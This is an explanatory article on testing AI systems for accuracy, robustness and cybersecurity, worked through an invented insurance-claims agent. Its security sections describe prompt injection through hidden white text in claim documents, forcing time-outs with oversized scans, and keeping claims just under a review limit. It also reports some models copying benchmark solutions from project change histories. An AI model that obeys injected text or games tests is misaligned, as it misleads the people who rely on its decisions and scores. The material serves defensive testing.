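# Testing AI systems separately for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

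## What the three kinds of test measure

An AI system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity each need their own kind of test. Accuracy is how often the system gives the correct result on data like that it will meet in normal use. Robustness is how well it keeps working, or fails safely, when its input or surroundings go wrong without anyone intending it. Cybersecurity ("security" for short) is how well it resists people who deliberately try to change its behaviour, extract its data or make it unavailable. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act also lists the three as separate requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness requirement as covering unintentional causes and the cybersecurity requirement as covering deliberate acts.

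A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. This section uses an invented example, with illustrative numbers, of an insurance company's assistant that reads a claim form, looks up the policy through a database tool, and then approves the payment or refers the claim to a person. The job is fairly realistic. According to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*, the insurer Suncorp planned to use five AI agents in parts of its claims process, and its design for the whole process had agents checking coverage and calculating settlements. Kranthi Nekkalapu, an AI executive at Suncorp, told a conference that "things may be broken or there may be some sort of attack", which is the difference between robustness and security. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), from the EU's insurance authority, lists "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity"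 among six areas for insurers to manage, even in AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk class.

### The assistant and its parts

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model cannot look up a policy or pay anyone. Ordinary software gives it the claim form, sends its requests to the database and the payment service, and returns the replies. Each request is a tool call, and a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools is an agent. The system is everything used to process the claim: the model, the surrounding software, the company's written instructions, the database, the payment service, and the rules for when a person must review the claim.

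Testing requires a test set, which is a collection of cases to run, such as old insurance claims, and a test oracle, which is the rule or person that decides whether an output is acceptable. For a claim, the oracle may be an experienced claims handler who checks the output against the policy wording. This is slow and expensive. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes the problem as a general one, because many desired properties are hard to write down as a rule and people who know the field have to judge outputs by hand.

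The oracle also has to check the outcome of a test run rather than its transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two with the example of a flight-booking agent, which can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. For the claims assistant, the outcome is the payment order or referral that exists when the run ends.

### Two averages and a worst case

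Write *x* for one claim and *D* for the mix of claims the company will receive. Let *ok* be 1 when the oracle accepts the result and 0 when it does not. Then:

**Accuracy** = the average of *ok*(*x*), over claims *x* drawn from *D*

Zhang and colleagues define correctness in nearly the same way, as the probability that the system's answer matches the true answer on an item of future data. Nobody has future data, so in practice a tester samples some claims, counts the share that the system gets right, and hopes that the sample stands in for what is coming. (Where a plain share suits the task badly, another metric can take the place of *ok*.)

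To test robustness, the tester adds faults. The fault profile *F* lists the faults in the test, with their frequency and duration. It might include a scan with a missing page, a policy number with two digits swapped, and a database that stops responding for thirty seconds. The symbol *f* stands for one fault in the list.

**Robustness** = the average of *ok*(*x*, *f*), over claims *x* drawn from *D* and faults *f* drawn from *F*

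The number has no clear meaning unless *F* is stated. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how standards might assess robustness, insists that the question "robustness to what?" be answered. It rejects a goal like "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague, because a model may handle many variations within its own field and fail completely on input from another.

The oracle changes here as well. If the policy database is down, referring a valid claim to a person is acceptable, although the same referral would be a mistake on a normal day. An older definition that Zhang and colleagues take from the IEEE, an engineers' association, covers only whether a system can "function correctly" under invalid inputs or stressful conditions, so it excludes safe failure. If safe failure counts as robust, however, an assistant that referred every claim would get a perfect robustness score, so the share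 of referrals has to be reported alongside that score.

Zhang and colleagues measure robustness by how much accuracy drops when the disturbance is added. This drop is useful to know, but it can mislead on its own. For example, an assistant that handles 60% of clean forms and 60% of damaged forms correctly would have a drop of zero, but it would still be a poor choice because it gets 40% of the forms wrong.

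Let *T* be the set of attacks available to an attacker with a stated level of access and effort. For example, the attacker can submit claims but cannot log in to the database, and can put in two days' work. Let *held*(*a*) be the probability that the attacker fails to reach their goal using attack *a*.

**Security** = the lowest value of *held*(*a*), over all attacks *a* in *T*

This line no longer includes *D*, because the attacker writes the claim and the tester has no grounds for assuming that it resembles other people's claims.

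Image recognition researchers have drawn the same distinction for years. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average performance over kinds of damage common in natural images, weighted by roughly how often they occur. It defines adversarial robustness as the classifier's worst performance over small changes tailored to it. The paper measures the average with a fixed set of 75 corruptions that anyone can run against any classifier. A fixed set cannot measure the worst case, because the most damaging change depends on the classifier.

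### What a pass means

Testers can estimate an average fairly easily by drawing claims at random and counting the good results, and the estimate becomes more stable as the sample grows. If some oddity makes the assistant fail on one claim in 10,000, a test of 500 claims will probably miss it, but missing it will hardly change the estimate because so few claims are affected.

Suppose instead, again with illustrative figures, that one phrasing in 10,000, in a note attached to a claim, makes the assistant approve the payment every time. A tester who tries 500 phrasings at random has about a 95% chance of never hitting it, and even 10,000 random tries leave a 37% chance. The average success rate over random phrasings is 0.01%, which is correct but nearly useless, because an attacker who finds the phrasing will keep using it on later claims. A security tester therefore has to search much as an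 attacker would, by keeping phrasings that partly worked and changing them.

Cybersecurity test results also err in one direction, leaving aside noise in measuring each attack. They can overstate a system's security but not understate it, because the worst attack a tester tried cannot be worse than the worst attack available. One successful attack proves a weakness, but a week without one shows only that this tester, with this access and this much effort, found nothing. An accuracy score can be too high or too low, and it forecasts the coming months as long as the coming claims resemble the test claims. A robustness score also works as a forecast, with the extra condition that faults arrive about as often as *F* assumes.

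An average is an imperfect measure of how a system handles accidents, because it counts how often failures happen but ignores how much they cost. If a database glitch once a year attaches a stranger's policy to a claim and the company pays out €200,000 (an illustrative figure), the glitch will barely change the average. A careful tester may therefore also want to measure the worst case for a few accidents. This is still a robustness test, because nobody chooses when the glitch happens.

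### One claim, several ways to fail

A customer claims €2,400 (an illustrative sum) for a ruined kitchen floor under a policy that covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. The plumber wrote on page two of the report that the joint had been dripping for months, so the correct result is a referral.

The assistant fails on accuracy if it has a complete form, a working database and an honest customer, but misreads "pipe failure" on page one as a burst pipe and approves the payment.

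On another day, the policy lookup times out and the surrounding software returns an empty list of exclusions, so the assistant approves the claim. This is a robustness failure because the safe course was to stop, even though everything the model received pointed to payment.

The customer might instead add a line to the report in white text on a white background, stating that an inspector has already cleared the claim and that no exclusion applies. If the assistant then approves the claim, the failure is one of security. The white text is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions.

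The payment log shows the same €2,400 payment in all three cases, but the repairs have little in common. Clearer instructions about leaks might fix the misreading but wouldn't fix the time-out, which needs a rule that blocks payment when a reply is empty. Neither change would stop a claimant's text from steering the decision.

A single failure can also be both a robustness problem and a security problem. Suppose a claimant hears that the system approves claims when the database lookup times out, and attaches a 900-page scan big enough to cause a time-out. A robustness test that deliberately cut off the database would have revealed the approval without an attacker, and a security test would have revealed that an outsider can cause the time-out at will. The fault profile may put time-outs at one claim in 2,000 (illustrative), but that rate doesn't apply to a claimant who causes them deliberately.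 More generally, according to Zhang and colleagues, low robustness can leave a system open to attack, but it is only one cause of insecurity, and stealing a copy of the model, for example, is a different kind of security problem.

### The disputed border

Much of the literature draws the line between robustness and security differently. The standard case is the adversarial example, an input someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Judged by intent, this is an attack, but machine-learning researchers usually classify it as a robustness problem. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) already remarked that "adversarial robustness" had often become interchangeable with "robustness".

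Recent papers still use "robustness" to cover deliberate attacks. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) measures robustness by the worst loss of performance under an explicit threat model, which is nearly the definition of security given above. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, uses the word in its discussion of misuse for a system that keeps working as intended while people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, and treats the accidental kind of robustness separately. Standards also mix the two. *Lost in Vagueness* reports that ISO/IEC 25059 lists adversarial data alongside invalid data and environmental conditions.

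Others do sort by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes an intentional adversary in its definition of security, and *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) separates its "real-world robustness" from anything that assumes an attacker. Nolte and colleagues place adversarial robustness inside cybersecurity. Some experimental evidence supports the separation. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reported that the two kinds of robustness were independent in neural networks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also separates unintentional harm from intentional threats, but then groups its chapters by remedy, which is sensible for someone planning repairs. It puts robustness with safety because they share defences, and security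 with privacy because they share access controls and encryption.

Language models make robustness harder to separate from cybersecurity, because the same sentence can get into a document by accident or by design. Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, describes a developer who connected a chatbot to the documentation of Willison's own software and asked it about the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil, although nobody had attacked it. The release notes contained a sample prompt, "Pretend to be a witty gerbil", and the search step, which always returns the nearest passage however poor the match, had passed that text to the model. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software risks, includes a separate scenario for unintentional injection alongside the deliberate ones.

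Both cases have the same underlying weakness. According to guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a model can't reliably tell instructions from data unless the application around it enforces the difference. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measures this weakness directly, without considering intent, by placing a probe text once in the instructions and once in the data and comparing what the model does. If the behaviour is much the same, the model separates instructions from data poorly.

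This reference still sorts inputs by intent. Suppose a plumber's invoicing software prints "Insurer: please approve and settle directly with the contractor" at the foot of every invoice. That footer belongs in the fault profile, but the same words from a fraudster belong among the attacks. The reason is the sampling problem. A tester can count how often such footers occur in old invoices, but a fraudster's wording has no frequency to count, because the fraudster will rewrite it until it works.

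Separating robustness from cybersecurity by intent has drawbacks. The same text may have to appear in both tests, and if separate teams run them, each may assume the other has it covered. Logs don't record intent, so a company reviewing a bad payment often can't tell which test should have caught it. Some cases are hard to classify. A customer who writes "I've been with you for twenty years, please just approve this" wants to sway the result but is hardly an attacker. Readers of the research also have to check how each paper uses the terms, since a high "robustness" figure may be about attacks. Nolte and colleagues point out a conflict within EU law, because the older Cybersecurity Act counts unintentional threats as cyber threats too.

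### Why testing the model does not test the system

Most machine-learning research tests models, but the kitchen claim goes through a system. Nolte and colleagues list what else a system can contain: user interfaces, sensors, databases, network components, and software that prepares the model's input or processes its output. If the model is tested alone, with the text of the claim and the exclusion for slow leaks, it may recommend a referral every time. That test would miss the time-out failure, which began in the software that turned a missing reply into an empty list. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that tests on historical data outside the real environment cannot show what happens when data go missing or calls arrive late. Anthropic defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and the software around it working together.

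A tester can only roughly estimate a system's accuracy by measuring each part and combining the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the form reader gets 98% of forms right, the lookup finds the right policy 99% of the time, and the model decides correctly on 97% of what reaches it. If errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the result, the system would be right about 94% of the time. But real errors aren't independent. A smudged form that the form reader misreads may also leave the model with a more doubtful case, or a later step may catch the mistake. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can grow or vanish as they pass through a system. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as calling for an assessment of each component and then an aggregate, and they name the dependence between components as a difficulty to work out. Testing the parts helps to locate a fault, but measuring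 how often claims come out right requires running whole claims through the whole system.

The mismatch can also make a model look more dangerous than the system that contains it. For example, a fixed rule outside the model that sent every claim above €1,000 (an illustrative limit) to a person would have stopped the €2,400 payment in every version of the story, including the one with white text, however easily that text misled the model. A claimant who knew about the rule could still avoid review by asking for €990.

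## Testing accuracy on realistic data

An accuracy test runs a sample of ordinary cases through the whole system and counts how many results are right. Most of the work and most of the mistakes come earlier, when the tester chooses the cases and decides the right answer for each.

### Choosing the cases and the answers

The tester starts by writing down what the system is for. For the claims assistant, that might be household claims of up to €10,000 (an illustrative limit) that private customers submit online. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to state what they leave out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU and the United States. It covers automated tests of models and leaves agents to other documents, but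 it notes that many of the same practices apply to agents.

The description determines which claims belong in the sample. A simple and sound method is to list every matching claim that arrived in the past year and draw 1,000 at random. The list has to be complete, because one limited to claims that handlers settled within a month would leave out disputed claims, and one limited to February would leave out claims from summer storms.

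Each claim then needs a right answer. The company has already decided all of these claims, but handlers make mistakes, and if the old decisions were used as the answers, an assistant that repeated those mistakes would be marked correct. It is safer to have two experienced handlers judge each claim separately, without seeing the old decision or the assistant's, and to have a third settle disagreements. Anthropic describes a good test task as one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the handlers keep disagreeing about some kind of claim, the policy wording is probably ambiguous, and the score on those claims won't be a good measure of the assistant's accuracy.

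The team also has to hold back the final test claims while it adjusts the assistant's instructions. Otherwise it will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those claims. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks failing to hold back test cases among the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning a model for a test, and suggests as a rule of thumb reserving 20–30% of the cases for the final result.

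### When percent correct misleads

Suppose that the assistant also flags suspected fraud for an investigator, and that 20 of the 1,000 claims are fraudulent. (All figures in this example are illustrative. Ordinary fraud, such as an invented burst pipe, belongs in the accuracy test because catching it is part of the job. Text meant to manipulate the assistant belongs in the security test.) An assistant that never flagged anything would be right about 980 claims, or 98%. Compare it with an assistant that gets these results:

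| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 955 |

This assistant is right about 970 claims, or 97%, so it scores lower than the one that does nothing. Two other metrics bring out the difference:

**Precision** = the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent = 15/40 = 37.5%

**Recall** = the share of fraudulent claims that the assistant flags = 15/20 = 75%

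The assistant that never flags anything has a recall of zero. Whether the second assistant's 75% recall is worth 25 false alarms depends on what each error costs. If a missed fraud costs €5,000, an investigation costs €50, and investigators always recognise fraud, then never flagging costs €100,000 per 1,000 claims, while using the second assistant costs €27,000. The second assistant is cheaper as long as an investigation costs less than €1,875.

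Twenty frauds are very few to test on, so a tester may build a special set with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims. Recall measured on such a set carries over to normal use, but precision does not. With the same error rates, 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims would produce 375 correct flags and about 13 false ones, a precision of about 97%. In normal use, most of the flagged customers would be honest.

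### The margin of error on 92%

Now take the assistant's main job, approving or referring claims, and suppose that it handles 920 of the 1,000 claims correctly (again an illustrative figure). The score is 92%, but a different 1,000 claims from the same year would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 90 to 94%. If the tester repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the assistant's true accuracy. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many claims.

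*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The insurer cares about the wider population, and the formula above is valid for that. For the fixed set, the formula gives too wide an interval because it allows for chance in which questions were chosen. Evaluators often report no interval at all, and *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for these calculations to help change this.

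The formula is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. If the assistant caught 20 frauds out of 20, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, an alternative, gives about 84 to 100%. For the 15 frauds out of 20 in the table, it gives about 53 to 89%, so the 75% recall is a rough estimate.

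Results for individual groups are less precise when the groups are small. Suppose 900 of the claims were in the country's main language and 100 were in other languages, and the assistant got 850 and 70 of them right. The overall score is still 92%, but it combines about 94% for the first group with 70% for the second. The Wilson interval for the smaller group runs from about 60 to 78%, which is wide but still well below 94%. The tester can narrow it by drawing extra claims from that group, as long as the group still counts for only its real 10% share in the overall score. Choosing the groups before seeing the results also helps. About one 95% interval in twenty misses the true value, so a tester who checks twenty groups will quite often find one that looks bad by chance.

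### Running the same claim more than once

A language model may approve a claim on one run and refer it on the next. Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each, at two temperature settings, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst runs of the same agent at the same setting differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores varied even at temperature zero. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expenses task and 0.10 on another.

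A tester who repeats each task can report how often the system succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. One agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.5% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% all five times. The 76.2% is useful to a programmer who can try five fixes and keep one that works, but not to an insurer, which pays on the first decision. The insurer should forecast accuracy from the average attempt. The 49.1% is relevant if the insurer wants two customers with the same claim to get the same answer.

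The share of tasks that an agent solves on every attempt can't be calculated from its average success rate alone. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts and so has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The same calculation for a 63.5% success rate over five attempts gives about 10%, far below the 49.1% that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, but their agent solved many tasks every time and never solved many others.

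Running the same 1,000 claims five times averages out the model's own variation but not the luck of which claims got into the sample. Putting all 5,000 results into the formula would therefore make the interval too narrow. Each run also has to start from a clean state, because a payment left in the test database by the first run could make the same claim look like a duplicate in the second. Computing resources can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the setups with the most and the fewest resources was 6 percentage points on one coding test.

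### How accuracy tests go wrong

Even widely used tests can grade answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report and grades its fix by running software tests that the agent cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the report left out. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that the model had trouble solving. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that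 accept wrong answers.

The same investigation found that the answers had leaked into the models' training data, because the bug reports and their fixes are public. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and its official fix word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

The replacement had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents marked 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Faults can raise scores as well as lower them, since some tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes passed. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks,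 but by either of OpenAI's counts fewer than 73% of those tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones.

An insurer's private claims are less likely to be in a model's training data, but the assistant can still use its tools to look up the answer to an old claim if the policy database already shows what the company paid. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a similar problem with SWE-Bench Pro, which Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. To prevent this, the insurer's tester should restore the database to its state on the day each claim arrived.

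Graders make mistakes as well. Because claims handlers are slow and expensive, a team may ask a second language model to mark the results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its errors distort the score. Write *θ* for the true accuracy, *q*₁ for the share of right results that the grader accepts, and *q*₀ for the share of wrong results that it rejects. On average:

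**Reported score** = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of right results and rejects 80% of wrong ones. An assistant with a true accuracy of 92% would then score too low, at 89%, while one with a true accuracy of 60% would score too high, at 65%.

If the tester knows the two error rates, turning the formula round recovers the true accuracy:

***θ*** = (reported score + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

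Here, (0.89 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.92. To estimate the error rates, handlers have to mark some of the same results as the grader, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the final interval. In one example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the interval to below 10 percentage points took about 200 human-marked results, however many the grader marked. The error rates may also change when the assistant's model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that evaluators need to justify using one set of human-marked results to correct the scores of several models.

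Simple rule-based graders avoid some of this, but they can be too rigid. Anthropic reports that one of its models scored 42% on a research test whose grader rejected "96.12" because it didn't match "96.124991…". After the company fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%.

### What a good result licenses

If the sample and the answers are sound, the tester can say that this version of the assistant correctly handles about 92% of claims like those sampled, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 94%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the sample leaves out summer storms, adding more winter claims will narrow the interval but won't correct the estimate.

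The result also doesn't measure accuracy on inputs left out of the sample, and data cleaning often removes the broken ones. Whoever prepares the 1,000 claims may drop those with truncated scans or missing policy numbers, because they crash the export or because nobody can agree on the right answer. Similarly, OpenAI says experts reviewed 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified and kept 500, filtering out those with vague descriptions or other faults. This made grading fairer, but people at work write vague bug reports, and the score doesn't show how an agent would handle them.

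Suppose that cleaning removed 6% of the insurer's incoming claims before the tester drew the sample. Even if the 92% is exactly right for the remaining claims, accuracy over all incoming claims could be anywhere from 86.5%, if the assistant fails on every removed claim, to 92.5%, if it handles them all correctly. The tester should report how many claims were removed and why. The tester should also keep the removed claims, because they are real examples of the malformed input needed for a robustness test.

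## Testing malformed and unusual input

The claims removed during data cleaning show what has gone wrong so far, but claims will eventually be broken in other ways. A tester therefore also uses the input specification, which describes a valid claim, to write claims that break its rules one at a time. In these tests, the database and other tools work normally, and nobody is trying to cheat.

### From the claim form to a list of tests

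Some rules in a specification concern a single field, and others concern how the fields fit together. Each rule suggests an input that only just obeys it and one or more that break it. For the claims assistant, part of the list might look like this (all the rules are illustrative):

| Part of the claim | Rule | Test input | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy number | Two letters and eight digits | Empty field | Ask the customer |
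| Phone number | At least six digits | "123" | Decide as usual, with a warning |
| Amount | No more than €10,000 | €10,000.00 | Decide as usual |
| Amount | No more than €10,000 | €10,000.01 | Refer |
| Name | Matches the policy | "Müller" arrives as "MÃ¼ller" | Repair the name or refer |
| Description | Up to 4,000 characters | 40,000 characters | Reject and state the limit |
| Description | German or English | Polish | Refer to someone who reads Polish |
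| Plumber's report | Complete | File cut off after page one | Ask for the rest |
| Plumber's report | Readable | Badly blurred photo | Ask for a new photo |
| Whole claim | Dates agree | Form gives 3 May, report gives 12 March | Refer and point out the conflict |

In the kitchen claim, the plumber's remark about months of dripping was on page two. If the file is cut off after page one, the assistant reads about a pipe failure but not a slow leak, and may approve the €2,400 by mistake.

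The garbled name is an encoding error. Computers store letters as numbers, and a program that uses the wrong table to turn the numbers back into letters can print "ü" as "Ã¼". A claims handler would guess the name at once, but an exact search of the policy database would find no match.

### Deciding what is acceptable

The last column of the table is the test oracle. In an accuracy test, the oracle is usually the known right answer, but nobody can say whether the company should pay a claim when half the report is missing. The tester instead has to decide what behaviour is acceptable: rejecting the input, asking the customer, referring the claim to a person, or answering with a warning. It is best to write down this decision before the test, because a confident output can easily look reasonable afterwards.

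The tester also has to separate changes that make a question unanswerable from changes that only make the answer harder to find. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about spreadsheets. Seven of its 19 kinds of change remove necessary data or make it contradictory, so a model should refuse or ask for clarification. The other 12, such as shuffling rows or converting and relabelling units, leave the answer intact, so a model should still find it. In a claim, swapping two pages of the plumber's report leaves the answer intact, but deleting page two removes data the model needs.

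It can be hard to make an input that has no answer. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, altered 91 tax cases by removing a figure or adding a contradictory statement. They had to discard cases in which the remaining facts still determined the tax, and eight supposed contradictions that were actually consistent, such as "does not file jointly" next to "files separately". Had they kept those cases, the test would have marked models wrong for answering them correctly.

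Some parts of a poor scan may be readable while others are not. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred or covered characters on cards, receipts and invoices and sorted them by how well a person could still read them. A model had to transcribe clear characters and partly hidden ones that a person could recognise, but leave a blank for unreadable ones. The same rule would suit a policy number with two digits hidden by a coffee stain, because an assistant that guessed the digits could look up someone else's policy.

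### Boundary values and fuzzing

Boundary-value tests try inputs at a limit and just on either side of it, because programmers often make mistakes there. If someone wrote "less than €10,000" where the rule is "no more than €10,000", claims for €9,999.99 and €10,000.01 would both be handled correctly, and only a claim for exactly €10,000 would expose the error. That claim is an edge case, since it is valid but at the limit of what the system was designed for. When the limit is in the model's written instructions rather than in code, the model may apply it inconsistently, so the tester should repeat these cases.

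Some limits aren't in any specification. *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rotated document images before a model read them. Accuracy fell once the angle passed several tens of degrees, then recovered around 180°. A tester who tried only upright and upside-down pages would have missed the problem, so angles in between are worth testing too.

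Faults also occur together. If a form has ten fields and five odd values for each, there are 50 tests with one odd value and 1,125 with two, but about 60 million combinations in all. Testing the pairs is practical and can find problems that single faults don't reveal. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested GPT-5.1 on images of text with ten pairs of visual faults. Coarse pixels and a snow pattern together cut its accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop nearly twice the sum of the drops from each fault alone. Several other pairs reduced accuracy by less than the sum of their separate drops.

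Fuzzing uses a program, called a fuzzer, to generate odd inputs automatically. The fuzzer might take real claims and delete a field, repeat a page, or insert a thousand blank lines, producing 100,000 variants overnight. Files of random data are less useful, because the upload page will reject nearly all of them before they reach the assistant.

Nobody can judge 100,000 results by hand, so the oracle for fuzzing is a short list of rules that apply to every claim. For example, the system must reply within two minutes and must never pay without a policy number or pay more than the customer asked for. When a variant breaks a rule, the tester saves it and undoes its changes one by one until only those that cause the failure remain. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and missing checks, but it would overlook a wrong payment for a slow leak, because that payment breaks none of these rules.

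### Changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing compares two runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right decision. The tester changes a claim in a way that shouldn't affect the decision, such as writing "3 May 2026" as "2026-05-03", and checks that the decision stays the same. Other changes should move the decision in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding "the joint had been dripping for months" to a report should never turn a referral into an approval. Because the test only compares the two runs, an assistant that makes the same mistake in both will pass.

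CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, did much to popularise such tests for language software. Testers list the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, and write three kinds of test for each: simple cases with known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. The tests exposed serious failures in commercial products that classified text as positive or negative.

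*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used 36 rules of this kind in about 550,000 comparisons on GPT-4 and two open models. On average, 18% of the comparisons broke the rule, with a range from 0 to 80% depending on the rule. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), by a member of the same group, reports that only about 62% of 937 breaks checked by hand were real faults in the model. If those were typical, the real failure rate would be nearer 11%. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70% depending on the rule and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the group's testing tool.

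Many false alarms come from the ambiguity of language. A program that rewords claims might replace "burst pipe" with "leaking pipe", which means nearly the same in conversation but something different under a policy that excludes slow leaks. Chance variation between runs also causes false alarms. Suppose the assistant changes its decision on 4% of claims when the tester runs them twice unchanged, and on 6% when the tester rewords them between runs. The rewording then accounts for only about two of the six percentage points.

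### How sensitive current models are to wording and format

Some reported effects of prompt format are large. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, from a 2024 study that varied features such as spacing and capitalization. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by 30 points. These are extreme cases, and the insurer writes its own prompts, so it can choose a format that works and keep it. However, someone might later reformat the prompt without repeating the tests. The insurer also can't control customers' typos and phrasing.

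Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested both sorts of change on newer models. They altered the questions in widely used tests and had people and a language model check samples of the altered questions. In 99.8% of the checked cases, the question still contained everything needed to answer it. For two commercial models, the average loss over six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points, was:

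| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around it | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures are for the most harmful variant in each group, so the average typo does less harm. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and might do better with more. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only slightly. Its average loss from three word-level changes fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Multiple-choice questions are very different from insurance claims, so the insurer can't use these numbers as a forecast. The results do show that typos were still a problem for strong models in 2025.

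A team choosing a model should also compare the candidates on messy text. When Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models, a single change to the questions altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

### Poor scans

Research on damaged images began with photographs of objects, as in the benchmark with 75 fixed corruptions described earlier. Documents add a difficulty, because a little blur can make one digit look like another, and every later calculation will then use the wrong digit. Cheng and colleagues adapted the older method to 812 questions about images such as receipts, handwriting, charts and tables. They tested 18 systems on these images with five kinds of damage, each at three strengths. In the worst condition, the systems kept on average 83% of their original accuracy on documents and similar images, but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. An insurer might therefore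 want to test repair estimates laid out as tables separately from letters.

Cheng and colleagues left out heavy pixelation, although it did the most damage in their trial, because it made the text unreadable. That was sensible for comparing how well models read, but the insurer's test should include some unreadable photos, with a request for a new photo as the acceptable result. The researchers also say they did not try to simulate real damage. Their scores therefore can't predict how a system will handle customers' crumpled receipts and dim phone photos, so the insurer has to collect examples of those itself.

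### What the robustness ratio hides

Researchers often summarise such tests with a ratio:

**Robustness ratio** = the smaller of (accuracy under stress / accuracy on clean input) and 1

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula, and Cheng and colleagues average it over their 15 conditions. The formula is capped at 1 because stress occasionally raises a score. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.2's font recognition score rose from 53.5% to 61.8% after light image compression.

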